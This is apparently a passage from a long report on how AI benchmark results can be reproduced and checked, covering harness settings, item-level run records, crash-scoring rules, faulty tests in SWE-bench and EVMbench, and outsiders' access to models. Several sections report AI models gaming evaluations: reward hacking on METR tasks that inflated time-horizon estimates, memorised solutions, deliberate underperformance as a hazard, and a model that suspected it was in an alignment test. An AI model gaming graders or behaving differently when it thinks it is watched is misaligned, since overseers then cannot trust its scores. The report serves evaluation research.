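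A vague description of the harness is probably enough for a reader who only wants to know which models are generally stronger. Shi and colleagues ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks, and the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. Comparisons between closely matched models are less reliable without that detail. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra in the Pi harness and Claude Fable 5.2 in the Hermes harness tie for the top pass rate, at 65.3%.

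A different setup can also expose a flaw that an exact copy would repeat. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that a harness included with tau-bench shows the model worked examples before each task, and that some of these examples overlap with the test. Anyone who re-runs the official code gets the same inflated result.

An outsider who re-runs an evaluation with a different setup can't check the developer's published score or explain a difference between the two scores. Epoch AI's 33% for DeepSeek's model did not refute the reported 57.6%, because the setups differed. With DeepSeek's exact harness and settings, an outsider could first try to reproduce the 57.6%, then replace one part at a time until the score fell. If the exact copy also gave 33%, the harness would no longer be a likely explanation, and DeepSeek would have to look at its own run.

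Evaluators who change their own setup also need to link their old results to their new ones. According to OpenAI, METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, reported the change and re-tested models in the new setup when it enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software. Readers can then compare the old and new estimates for the same model to see how much the new setup changed them.

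## What publishing item-level results and run records adds

Evaluators can also publish more detailed results instead of describing their methods in more detail. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) asks researchers to break scores down by the features of the test items that affect performance, and to release each system's result on each item, along with the items and their labels.

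A program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Readers could not have seen this gap from the average, which would have been higher if the testers had used more light-skinned faces. In another case, an AI system beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed some cancers that all six had found.

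Readers who have item-level results can choose which groups to compare, while a published breakdown covers only the groups its author thought of. Few readers had such results in 2023. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They thought researchers had little incentive to do the extra work, and that many feared others would find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up findings first.

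### Databases of individual answers

Researchers have since built shared archives for such results. Every Eval Ever, a database run by Batzner and colleagues, held more than 200,000 overall scores in May 2026. Its optional companion file has an entry for each item, with the prompt, the model's output, the correct answer and the score. For an agent, the entry can hold the whole exchange, including every tool call. Contributors can correct or retract an accepted record but can't overwrite it. If two organisations report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both.

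Batzner and colleagues used the item-level files to investigate failed reproductions. They re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a test suite whose operators publish individual answers, and compared the old and new results item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but used different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only blank answers, all marked wrong, while the re-run produced real answers, most of them wrong. Someone comparing only the totals would have seen two low scores and might have mistaken them for a successful reproduction.

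*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a second archive, OpenEval, with 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Its creators examined 1,000 simple logic puzzles, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. They found groups of puzzles that models tended to get right or wrong together, and the puzzles in each group mostly had the same correct answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf". Some models may therefore have scored well partly because they favored animals that happened to be correct, and less because they could reason.

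### What a run record holds

For a question-and-answer test, the companion file is nearly the whole run record. An agent's record is longer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into three parts:

- *Inputs*: the task, the tools, the limits, and the instructions from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider.
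- *Execution*: each message from the model, each action it took, what came back (including errors), and why the run stopped.
- *Outputs*: the final submission, what the grader received, the grading criteria and the verdict.

An outsider with these records can re-score a test as follows:

1. Count the records and compare the total with the number of items and trials in the report. If some are missing, somebody left runs out.
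2. Apply the developer's scoring rule and check that it gives the published score.
3. Change one part of the rule, such as how it counts a crash, and calculate the score again.
4. Find the runs whose result changed and read them to judge which rule treats them more sensibly.

None of this requires new runs of the model, which can be expensive, although the outsider may have to pay for a grader if the rule uses one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and published all the logs. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, regenerating the results in Every Eval Ever could cost up to $370,000, not counting the agent tests and repeated runs.

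### Ten runs, two of which crashed

Suppose model A attempts ten tasks. It passes five, fails three, and crashes on the other two. One run crashed because the model deleted a file its tools needed, and the other because the evaluator's network went down. Model B passes six of the same tasks and fails the other four.

| How the scoring rule treats a crash | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
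| Leaves it out | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Counts it as a failure only if the model caused it | 5 of 9 (56%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Model A wins only under the second rule. Ten tasks are far too few to show which model is better, but the choice of rule also arises with a thousand. If the developer reports the number of crashes, readers can work out the first two rows themselves. For the third row, whose rule is probably the fairest, they need the run records to find out what caused each crash.

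### How evaluation software counts failed runs

In practice, readers seldom get even the number of crashes. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code in 50 public repositories that researchers use to test or train models. None of them reports how many runs failed, crashed or were skipped beside the main score. Eleven absorb serious failures into the score, 31 drop failures without a visible count, and nine log them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because one repository treats two kinds of test differently.)

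Evaluation programs also differ in how they handle an answer when the language model grading it returns no readable mark. FastChat, which runs the MT-Bench test, leaves the answer out of the average, while OpenAI's Evals library gives it the lowest available mark. A model whose answers often cause this would therefore score higher under FastChat's rule.

Masters and colleagues chose the 50 repositories by hand and don't claim that the sample represents all public releases. Their standard is strict enough that Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, doesn't meet it. Inspect AI reports errors by default, but users can set it to continue after an error, and it then gives no separate error count. Users of any of these programs could count the failures by hand and publish the number.

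Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two conventions give different values for comparable evidence. In the best-known case, the same weights of LLaMA-65B, a model Meta released in 2023, scored 63.7 on MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) with the original evaluation code and 48.8 with a popular testing library. The two programs used different prompts and extracted the answers differently. Neither came with the prompts and outputs that outsiders would need to work out how much each difference contributed to the gap.

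The researchers classify only five of the 37 cases as applying two conventions to the same output, so the list is weaker evidence about scoring rules than it first appears. Four of those five concern costs or token counts. For example, one request counts as 260,421 or 130,213 tokens, depending on how the software treats text re-read from a cache. The fifth compares two different agents' submissions to SWE-bench Verified, so most of the gap probably comes from the agents. In the other 32 cases, the prompt, the run or the definition of the measure may also have changed.

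### Changing only the scoring rule

Masters and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment in which they took saved outputs from public archives and graded them under different rules.

| Benchmark | What they varied | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | The code that runs or reads the answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA | The code that runs or reads the answers | 1.0 point |
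| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | A fixed rule or a language model as grader | 4.2 points |
| tau-bench | Checking the final database or the agent's actions | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Beating the median entry or winning gold | 20.9 points |

The largest change is on MLE-Bench, where 34.2% of the submissions beat the median human entry and 13.3% would have won gold. It is also the least surprising, because winning gold is harder than beating the median. The change matters mainly if a report gives a "pass rate" without saying which standard it used.

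The tau-bench result is more troubling because both scoring rules are reasonable ways to judge whether an agent handled a customer's request properly. One checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and the other checks whether the agent took the expected steps. Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher depends on the rule. Someone who used this test to choose between them probably wouldn't have known that the choice depended on the scoring rule.

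Masters and colleagues compared two agents on SWE-bench Verified, both using GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 problems, and Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded, so it wins under either rule. Outsiders can use records like these to support a ranking as well as to overturn one.

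These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are of little use for judging current AI. The experiment is still useful because evaluators face the same choice of rules with newer models. The effect could be smaller for a model that passes nearly every task on every criterion, because the choice of rules would change fewer results. It could be larger for newer agents that attempt longer tasks, which leave more room for crashes, partial successes and unusual solutions.

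Outsiders can also use records to find faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on the airline part of tau-bench, starting with tasks that nearly every agent failed. They had two language models judge from the logs whether each result should have counted as correct, then checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found errors or ambiguous instructions in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding five times out of five) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

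The rise in the average score is weak evidence that the removed tasks were faulty, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail would raise the average anyway. The check of each task is better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues also learned afterwards that another team had already reported many of the same faults. Because the tasks and logs are open, a sceptic can examine each of the 25 tasks and dispute whether it is faulty.

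### Equal averages, different mistakes

An average score doesn't show how often two models disagree. Two models that each score 70% on a 100-question test never disagree if they miss the same 30 questions and give the same wrong answers, but they disagree on 60 questions if one misses questions 1 to 30 and the other misses questions 31 to 60.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured how often real models with similar accuracy disagree. They used individual answers that others had already published for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, without rerunning the tests. On MMLU-Pro, models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

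Yang and Wang count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so these figures overstate how often one model is right and the other is wrong. The prompts were fixed and the models always picked their most likely answer, so chance explains little of the disagreement. But a single model would probably change some of its answers if the prompt were reworded, so some of the differences between models may not be stable.

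Researchers who use models as tools can get different findings depending on which model they choose. Yang and Wang had eight models mark pupils' essays from an earlier trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of marks showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human marks. The model that agreed best with the human markers did not give the estimate closest to theirs. The estimate depended on which essays a model marked wrongly, and a researcher would need the individual marks to identify them.

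### How far outsiders can rely on the records

A developer could edit the records or publish only the good ones. Every Eval Ever can store a checksum, a short code that no longer matches if somebody later alters the item-level file, but this doesn't help if the file was false from the start. In *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, the researchers checked a second time which attempts were valid. They did this without the evaluator's code, but they acknowledge that the check still relies on the evaluator's logs. Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that publishing records doesn't prevent selective reporting.

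Still, detailed records are harder to fake than a percentage, especially if outsiders can use the model. In the invented 20-question benchmark, the records would show which eight questions the model got right in all five trials. An outsider could ask it those eight once more. If it missed four, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the outsider would have needed only eight answers to find the discrepancy, instead of a hundred.

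A record of one run doesn't show what would happen in the next. Records of several trials help, because outsiders can see how much the results vary, but they don't show how the model would have behaved under different instructions. AssistantBench, for example, tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the right information. Outsiders can re-score those runs without a penalty for wrong answers, but they can't recover answers that the model never gave. Similarly, they can estimate the score with a smaller budget by ignoring successes that came too late, but they can't estimate it with a larger one.

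Reading the records takes time. Kapoor and colleagues' logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run, although much of that is probably the same text sent to the model repeatedly. *UserSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports that updating its checklist of problems takes about one working day of reading records per batch of tests. Language models can do much of the reading. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, Claude Sonnet 5 audits each run in minutes, tracing every reported number to the step that produced it. An AI auditor can be wrong, so Kirgis and colleagues advise checking a sample of its judgments against human ones. If the records are public, a sceptic can also repeat the audit with a different model. Someone who only wants to change how crashes count can use a short script instead of reading everything.

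The most serious drawback is that published records can leak the test. Even if the developer removes the questions, the model's answers may reveal them, and future models could learn from them. The proposal for standardised item-level releases suggests verified access or a delay before publication. A developer could also publish only an anonymous label and a result for each item. Outsiders could then recount the score and compare models item by item, but they couldn't check the grading.

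Full records, unlike a description of the method, let outsiders check how a scoring rule treated each run, whether any runs are missing from the total, and whether another reasonable rule would reverse a ranking. Records also remain useful after a model is withdrawn. In 2026, Masters and colleagues could still re-score the solutions that a May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced, without sending the model new requests.

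## Why a reproduced score can still be wrong

Outsiders who re-run a test also repeat any mistakes in its questions, answer key and grader, as the ten teams with the lenient grader did. In 2026, researchers found such errors in benchmarks that much of the industry had been using.

### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to AI by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A model might do well because it reasons well or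 because it has seen the problems before, and its score would be the same either way.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score by itself measures only how a model performs on a particular dataset. Anyone who wants to conclude more has to add assumptions, which they write as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. If M(F) and A are both true, the conclusion I follows. It doesn't follow from M(F) alone, no matter how many people have reproduced the measurement.

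Even the most modest conclusion needs assumptions. The average error of a model *f* on *n* questions is

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong response. To treat this as the error the model would make on new questions from the same source, the evaluator has to assume that the model is independent of the test questions, that each question is a separate random draw from the same source, and that there are enough of them. Contamination breaks the first of these assumptions.

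Freiesleben and Zezulka group the assumptions into five types of validity:

| Type | What has to be true | What the score then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The model is independent of the questions, which are a large enough random sample | The model would do about as well on new questions from the same source |
| External | Performance holds up on related tests and under other metrics | It would do about as well on other tests of the task |
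| Content | The questions represent the task, and the metric reflects success at it | It is this good at the task itself |
| Consequential | The metric reflects the costs and benefits of using the model | It would be this useful in practice |
| Auxiliary | The models are varied enough, and the data include everything relevant | No model could do much better |

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They apply this to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers built a new test set in the same way, the models did 11 to 14% worse. About a fifth of the original images could reasonably have had more than one label, and 120 of the 1,000 categories are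 dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores don't give a model's error rate on images in general. But the models' ranking barely changed on the new images, so a better ImageNet score is good evidence of a better image classifier.

Their case studies cover images, weather forecasts and people's life outcomes, where the prediction target is fairly definite. Language-model benchmarks are often presented as measures of something much vaguer, such as reasoning, so their content validity is harder to establish.

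### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues reviewed how the creators of language-model benchmarks justify them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522 that seemed to introduce a relevant benchmark. A team of 29 experts then read the 522 and kept 445.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to get, which can bias a test without its users noticing. AIME, for example, bans calculators,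 so its problems use convenient numbers, and a model's score on them may not predict how well it handles problems with awkward numbers.

These percentages describe only what the papers reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, and some of the evidence that creators did offer was weak. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact figures are uncertain. The review is good evidence that readers often have to supply the assumptions in A themselves, but it doesn't show how many benchmarks give misleading scores.

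### Whether similar benchmarks agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the benchmarks themselves. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, which is called convergence. If one measures reasoning and the other measures bias, their rankings should differ more, which is called discrimination.

The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They compared each pair of benchmarks using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. The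 team dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose answer formats had distorted the rankings, which left 48.

Capability benchmarks of the same concept tended to agree, but benchmarks of different concepts often agreed just as closely. For example, a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks of the same concept often didn't agree, and many of their correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative.

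A benchmark's ranking of models sometimes depended more on how it graded answers than on what it tested. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as grader) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that used free-text answers.

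The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Outsiders could reproduce it exactly and still learn more about the model's reasoning than about its bias.

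Correlations can't prove that a benchmark is invalid. A general ability that helps with everything could make scores on reasoning and knowledge tests agree even if each test measures its own subject well, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect. Weak agreement between safety tests may mean that "bias" covers several things. The researchers also grouped the tests themselves, because many creators describe their aims loosely. The results still help identify tests that need closer reading, and BBQ's questions offer a plausible explanation for its result.

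### Tests that rejected correct programs

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark became a standard part of model announcements, though developers ran it in different ways.

In February 2026, OpenAI went back to a 500-problem benchmark and audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model struggled to solve. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the other 362 weren't part of this audit.

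In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a piece of mathematical software, but the tests also checked repairs to two others. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

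If all 82 problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, no model could honestly score above 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Anyone who re-ran a model with the official tests would have seen the same correct programs fail.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could recall specifics of at least some problems or their original fixes. Bad tests therefore lowered published scores and memorization raised them, both by unknown amounts.

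OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The engineers found these weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review found them in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions.

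### Successes that were cheating

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group mostly sets a task's length by timing human experts. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

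OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's results first implied a horizon of about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that the model had passed some tasks by reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the grader instead of doing the work. After METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Another team using the same tasks and automatic grading would probably also have got about 13 hours, which would have looked like confirmation.

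METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to re-score them. This can't guarantee that they find every case. It also leaves them to decide what a cheating run says about the model's ability, and for the later GPT-5.6 Sol that decision changed the result enormously. METR (2026) gives three estimates from the same data:

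| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The problem has continued with newer models. The title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that they "are getting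 harder to measure".

Cheating isn't confined to METR's tasks, and researchers have obtained top scores on agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. In February 2026, OpenAI and the firms Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit security flaws in such programs. The benchmark has 120 known flaws from 40 public audits. In the detection part, a language model grades an agent's report by how many of the known flaws the report identifies.

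OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, examined some of the newest entries and concluded that at least four flaws listed as "high severity" could not be exploited. According to one entry, an attacker could drain funds by making a subtraction go below zero, but the contract's version of the programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. According to another, a customer could cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the second fails. An agent would gain marks for repeating these false claims and lose marks for correctly judging the code safe.

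OpenZeppelin also argued that contamination was likely. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models had training data up to mid or late 2025. The benchmark blocks web access during a test, but a model can still use what it learned in training. The overlap in dates makes contamination possible but doesn't show that any model remembered a particular flaw.

OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest here. But the benchmark is open, so readers can check OpenZeppelin's four arguments in the code instead of relying on its reputation. If the answer key had been secret, OpenZeppelin could have reproduced the scores without discovering these errors.

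A benchmark score can be reproduced even when the wider claim fails. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) used the benchmark's own software and got a top detection score of 47.5%, close to the original 45.6%. They also found the grader 99.2% accurate, but an accurate grader will still apply any mistakes in its answer key. EVMbench's creators had reported a 72.2% success rate on a selected set of exploitation tasks and concluded that agents' main difficulty was finding flaws, not exploiting them. Peng and colleagues then tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after all the tested models were released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents completed an exploit in 110 total attempts.

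This result counts against the conclusion about exploitation but is weaker evidence about contamination. The best detection rate was higher on the new attacks than on the old flaws, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation alone, although the two sets differ in difficulty. The new exploitation tasks were also harder by design, since the agents got no hints and had to make a profit. One of the three researchers works at BlockSec, another security company, and a second was an intern there.

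### Stating the claim and the checks

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 asks evaluators to say what kind of claim a test supports, because each kind needs a different setup:

- *Strongest performance*: what a system can do when evaluators try hard to bring out its best. They should use the strongest credible harness and budget and explain why these are a fair stand-in for what a capable user would have.
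- *Comparison*: whether one system beats another under equivalent conditions. The tasks, scoring and budget should stay fixed, with one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance.
- *Safeguard performance*: whether protections withstand an attack. Evaluators should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker they have in mind, within a stated budget.

A result can support one claim and not another. For example, a simple shared harness may be fair for comparing two systems but understate what either can do. An evaluator who says which claim the result is meant to support is stating I, in Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, which lets readers work out what A has to contain.

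OpenAI also asks evaluators to report how they looked for five hazards. Reward hacking and contamination can make a score too high, refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can make it too low, and broken problems can do either. Evaluators should report how many samples they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

A stated check is more informative if the evaluator also reports what it found. Apollo, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, which is a reason for caution that the scores alone would not reveal. The comparison samples showed no such signs.

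Detailed reporting doesn't remove the need to trust the evaluator. OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench problems had three engineers check each problem, and it still let dozens of faulty ones through.

### What exposed the errors

| Error | What investigators used | Could outsiders have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified | Problem descriptions, tests, reference solutions and results of repeated runs | Yes, since the problems and tests were public |
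| Cheating by GPT-5.4 | Records of individual runs | Only with the records, or by running the tasks themselves |
| Invalid answers in EVMbench | The contracts and the answer key | Yes, and OpenZeppelin did |
| BBQ's link to reasoning | Many models' scores on many benchmarks, plus the questions | Yes, at the cost of running the tests |

Investigators needed the tasks, the answer key or the runs to find these errors. None were found by reading the temperature, the prompt or the harness version. For SWE-bench, the 2024 reviewers had worked through all 1,699 problems, while the 2026 reviewers could use run results to concentrate on those that a strong model kept failing.

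Descriptions still helped. OpenZeppelin suspected contamination after comparing the audit dates with the dates of the models' training data, and readers can interpret METR's three estimates because METR states how it treated cheating. Reported settings help least in cases like those above, where the score would have reproduced, and much more when two teams get different scores, as with the harness and budget effects.

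### Whether validity is a separate matter

A critic might object that a developer has done what verification requires if others can check its count, for example that a model passed the tests on 400 of 500 problems. On this view, whether those tests measure programming ability is a separate question.

Reproducing a score can verify the narrowest claim. "The model's programs passed the tests on 400 problems" remains true even if half the tests are bad. But reports rarely word it that carefully. "The model solved 80% of the problems" assumes that programs pass the tests if, and only if, they solve the problem. The SWE-bench audits found incorrect programs that passed and correct ones that failed. Since most readers want to know what a model can do, they need to be able to check this assumption too.

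How separate reproducibility and validity are depends partly on what validity is. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe one view on which validity is a property of the test itself, for instance that the ability being tested causes the scores. On this view, a test could be valid even if nobody could find out. They prefer a view on which validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, so that the assumptions behind the conclusion are ordinary claims people can test. For example, six engineers can read a set of tests and agree that it rejects correct programs, and others can read the same tests and challenge that judgment. This is intersubjective verification of the assumptions rather than of the measurement.

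Reproducing a score can't settle a disagreement about what the benchmark measures. Two researchers might accept every fact about GSM8K and still dispute whether school word problems measure reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. If a developer limits its claim to school mathematics, outsiders can check that claim with a fresh set of problems, even if they never agree on what reasoning is.

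## What outside parties can reach

Outsiders need access to the model to check a claim about school mathematics with new problems. Most other checks need a model too, and outsiders may also lack the money for the runs or the right to publish the result.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the member governments of NAAIMES think evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable". They have not settled what information evaluators should share. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in practice, outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

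### What a checker needs

With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, and often the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's code, data and documents. Customers of a closed model have only black-box access, which is enough for only some checks.

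| What the outsider needs | Checks it makes possible | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model version, still available | Re-running, re-implementing, using a different test | A mismatch may only mean that the model has changed |
| Downloadable weights | The same three, for as long as anyone keeps a copy | The company can end all three by withdrawing the model |
| Sampling controls that really work | Re-running, re-implementing | The outsider tests a different setting from the reported one |
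| The developer's tools and harness | Re-running | The outsider has to rebuild them or use a different test |
| Complete reasoning traces | Re-scoring, when the verdict depends on how the model got its answer | A remembered answer may pass for a solved problem |
| A computing budget | Re-running, re-implementing, using a different test | Too few runs to tell a real gap from chance |
| Time before release | Any of the four, early enough to affect the release | The verdict arrives after people have begun to rely on the score |
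| Permission to publish | None by itself | Nobody else can learn of the verdict or challenge it |

Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers of closed models often show customers only a summary of this text. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read the traces when they need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo used these traces to find that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was taking an alignment test. Judged on its answers alone, the model scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a related one.

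Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need deeper access, including white-box access, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but its GPT-5.5 result supports the argument.

Outsiders also have to pay for their runs. The agent runs that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2025 cost about $1,800 per thousand, which many university groups could afford. Longer tasks with budgets of 100 million tokens cost far more. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warns of a world in which only people with tokens and computing hardware can do the research that holds AI companies to account. This is already largely true of the most demanding agent tests, but not of question-and-answer tests such as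 GPQA-Diamond.

Researchers need legal permission as well as money. They need an account to use a closed model, and the company can restrict it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reviews the policies of seven major companies and finds that many also block certain requests, which stops researchers from finding problems. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, adds that researchers risk claims for breach of contract or copyright. Some people who submitted comments to the agency wanted a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for such research. The agency also takes the companies' worries seriously, since access can expose trade secrets and weaken controls against misuse.

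### One score, three outsiders

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 70% of a benchmark of 200 repair tasks, with five attempts at each, and publishes the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule. Suppose also that in 60 of the 700 successful attempts, the model recognised the task and wrote out a fix it had memorised in training. These fixes are correct and pass the tests, so a reader can identify them as memorised only from the model's reasoning.

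| | Anyone, if the weights are open | A paying customer, if the model is closed | An evaluator with a private arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | A fixed copy | Whatever the company serves under that name | The copy that the company provides |
| Reasoning the outsider sees | All of it | A summary | All of it, if the agreement allows |
| Score from re-running the test | About 70% | About 70% | About 70% |
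| Score if remembered fixes count as failures | About 64% | Unknown | About 64% |
| Who can repeat the check | Anyone with the hardware | Other customers, until the model changes | Whoever else the company lets in |

The customer correctly reports a successful reproduction, since the model's programs did pass about 70% of the time. But even with a thousand more runs, the customer could not tell that some of these successes came from memory.

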